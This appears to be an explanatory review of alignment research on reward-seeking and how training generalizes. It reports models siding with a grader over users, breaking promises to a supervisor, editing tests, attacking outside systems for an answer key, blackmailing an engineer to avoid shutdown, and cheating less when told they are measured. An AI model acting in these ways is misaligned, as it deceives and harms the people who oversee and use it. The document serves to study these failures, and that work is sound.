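A model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore taught models that the grader rewards something different from what users want. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce invented memos, articles and textbooks that all treat some claim as true.

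They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and the measure was

grader gap = share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the users prefer them

The gap is positive when a model follows its grader and negative when it follows its users. In early trials, documents about only one party's preference did not work, because models assumed that others shared it. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and used them.

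The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. The documents covered only what the parties wanted, not how models behaved, so there was no behavior to imitate. Besides the grader and users, the parties were OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation. The experiments also covered two other style choices, quotation marks and error handling.

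To check the method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favored the grader when the two conflicted. The original model had also favored the grader, and this version had learned its trained behavior least well of the three.

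### Four stages of one o3 run

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the early one did, whichever party opposed it. Preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python tasks, but smaller and less consistent on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

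They also replaced coding style with honesty. In this evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise.

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
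| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap was 16 percentage points early in training and 78 later. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate close to the 87%, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it much less honest. It became honest when it learned that honesty earned reward. In a second evaluation, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

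The rise might occur simply because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. The small changes in the gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because a model that cares equally about two parties will have a gap near zero however well it remembers their wishes. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately and found that none adequately accounted for the rise. However, the result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and vigji's attempt to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3 failed.

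Comparing two other models before and after training also supports the link with reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where both learned to change the tests. On short Python tasks, this training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so the models had learned more than a particular way to cheat. But the transfer was between two kinds of coding task, and it was modest in Kimi.

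### How far a habit of cheating spreads

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether reward hacking could affect a model's behavior outside the tasks where it learned to cheat. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they combined training in real production coding environments with synthetic document fine-tuning and got strong and consistent misalignment. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* as evidence that reward hacking can spread to sabotaging research.

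*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* reports a much narrower spread in its own experiment, which used reinforcement learning alone. The model learned some shortcuts that depended on context and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become misaligned more broadly. The synthetic documents in the Anthropic study may have helped the cheating spread, perhaps by changing how that model understood its own actions. Comparing separate studies can't establish this, because other parts of the training could also explain the difference.

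*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic experiment that used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 production environments known to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The starting checkpoint never carried out such attacks.

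But when an evaluation had no clear grader, or no misaligned action that would earn a high reward, the trained model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. The habit of pursuing reward had spread to actions far more serious than a coding shortcut, but apparently only when a clear grader would reward them.

Hu and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence that separate shortcuts share a learned tendency. They worked with small models and simple monitors that detected only some of the reward hacks. During training, they confined what the model learned from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, and afterwards they removed those parameters. This could prevent hacks that the monitors had missed as well as those they had caught. If the hacks were all unrelated, removing what the model learned from the detected ones should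 have left the others intact.

### When the instructions permit the shortcut

Researchers can also keep the reward and the shortcut but tell the model in the training prompt that the shortcut is permitted, a method called inoculation prompting. The model may still learn to use the shortcut, but it no longer earns reward for doing something its instructions forbid or its developers oppose. Højmark and colleagues list the 2025 Anthropic study among the work showing that this partly prevents misconduct from spreading, though it can still lead to undesirable generalization.

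This suggests that which habit transfers to other tasks depends partly on what the act means in context. If a user asks for the quickest way to make a test pass, changing the test may be obedience, and rewarding it could strengthen instruction following. If the user asks for working code, the same change is deception, and rewarding it could strengthen a general willingness to deceive.

Another possible reason is that the permission makes the shortcut likely from the start, so training has less to change. This fits a result from *Teaching Claude Why*, a study of how to make good conduct carry over, in which Anthropic researchers did the opposite and put a prompt encouraging ruthlessness before examples of good behavior. Training on those examples reduced misconduct more than training without the prompt, presumably because the model had to learn to behave well despite the prompt.

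### Advice on ethical dilemmas

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that Claude models sometimes behaved badly as agents in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In most experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct in three dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

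| Examples used for supervised fine-tuning | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the agent behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |
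| The same kind of advice, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

Training the model on thousands of examples of agents behaving well in very similar situations had surprisingly little effect. To get better examples, Kutasov and colleagues gave extra instructions to the model that wrote them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. Its responses then tended to discuss the ethical problem instead of just passing over the opportunity to misbehave. The researchers removed the extra instructions before training on these responses.

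In the advice examples, a user faced the dilemma and the model only offered guidance in a chat, whereas in the test the model itself could act using tools. Even so, 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that were more like the test.

The more important difference appeared in a separate automated audit for a wider range of misconduct. Training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included the similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas.

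The advice barely helped without the final step of preparing the examples (last row of the table). In that step, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and rewrote the response to fit. The rewriting could have improved the response's reasons, its conclusions, or its care for the user's situation, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

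Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning in environments that targeted harmless behavior. This result is encouraging but limited, because those environments rewarded the same kind of conduct as the documents encouraged. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

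Models learned the constitution's contents better from the documents than from chats containing the same information. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to behave better in the blackmail test. Knowledge and behavior may support each other here, since a model can't apply a principle it hasn't learned. However, larger document sets could have improved recall and behavior independently, which weakens the correlation as evidence.

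### Good conduct that stays in one context

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team gave a less optimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The training on similar dilemmas fits this pattern, since it improved the test results but not the audit results.

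Some alignment training does carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each method targeted a known problem that benchmarks already measured. Reducing deception on an unfamiliar deception test requires less generalization than developing a character that holds up in any situation.

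Progress on cheating is also hard to interpret, because a model may cheat less when it is told that its behavior is being measured. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task designed to tempt it, but in 7% when the prompt stated that the environment measured agents' behavior. The same statement made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

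These are tentative results from one environment, as peralice acknowledges. The newer model cheated less than Fable 5.1 whether or not it was told about a measurement, so its improvement did not depend entirely on being told. But the improvement was 46 points when it was told and only 23 when it was not. A benchmark that resembles a test could therefore overstate what training has taught.

### Breadth, reasons or frequency of reward

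Grader-pleasing may spread without anyone intending it because the occasion for it arises so often. Reinforcement learning scores every rollout, so a model has a reason to attend to the scoring each time, while it almost never has an opportunity for blackmail. The trend across the o3 run fits this explanation, but the later checkpoints were also more capable and had seen more tasks, so the trend can't separate the effect of more rewards from the effect of more varied situations.

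The amount of training clearly isn't all that matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a small set of advice examples worked as well as a set of similar dilemmas 28 times its size, and did better in the audit. The model learned from these examples by imitation, without rewards. Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects. Still, most of the evidence on bad habits comes from training with rewards and most of the evidence on good ones from imitation, so a difference between the two kinds of habit may reflect the training method.

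Another experiment in the same study gives the most direct evidence about breadth. Kutasov and colleagues took chat environments that trained a model to refuse harmful requests, kept the users' messages, and added varied instructions and descriptions of tools. The tools were never useful, but training on the modified environments reduced misconduct in the test dilemmas somewhat faster than training on the originals. This resembles the benefit that agents got from irrelevant detail in ALFWorld and the web shop. However, the test dilemmas also involved tools, so the additions made training more like the test as well as more varied.

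The evidence that stated reasons help is stronger. The examples that lowered misconduct to 15% and those that lowered it to 3% used the same kind of dilemma, and in both the agent behaved well. A partial repeat with exactly 8,000 examples in each set gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. However, the extra instructions could have changed the agent's actions as well as its reasons. An agent told to be transparent may also report a problem to its superiors, while another would carry on without mentioning it. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would have to keep every action and final decision the same and replace only the explanation with text of equal length.

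A low rate of misconduct also doesn't show why the model behaves well. The late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and usually broke it when it believed the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues do not report a comparable test of the model trained on ethical advice. If researchers taught two copies of that model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards, and both still refused to blackmail, the refusal would not depend on expecting a reward.
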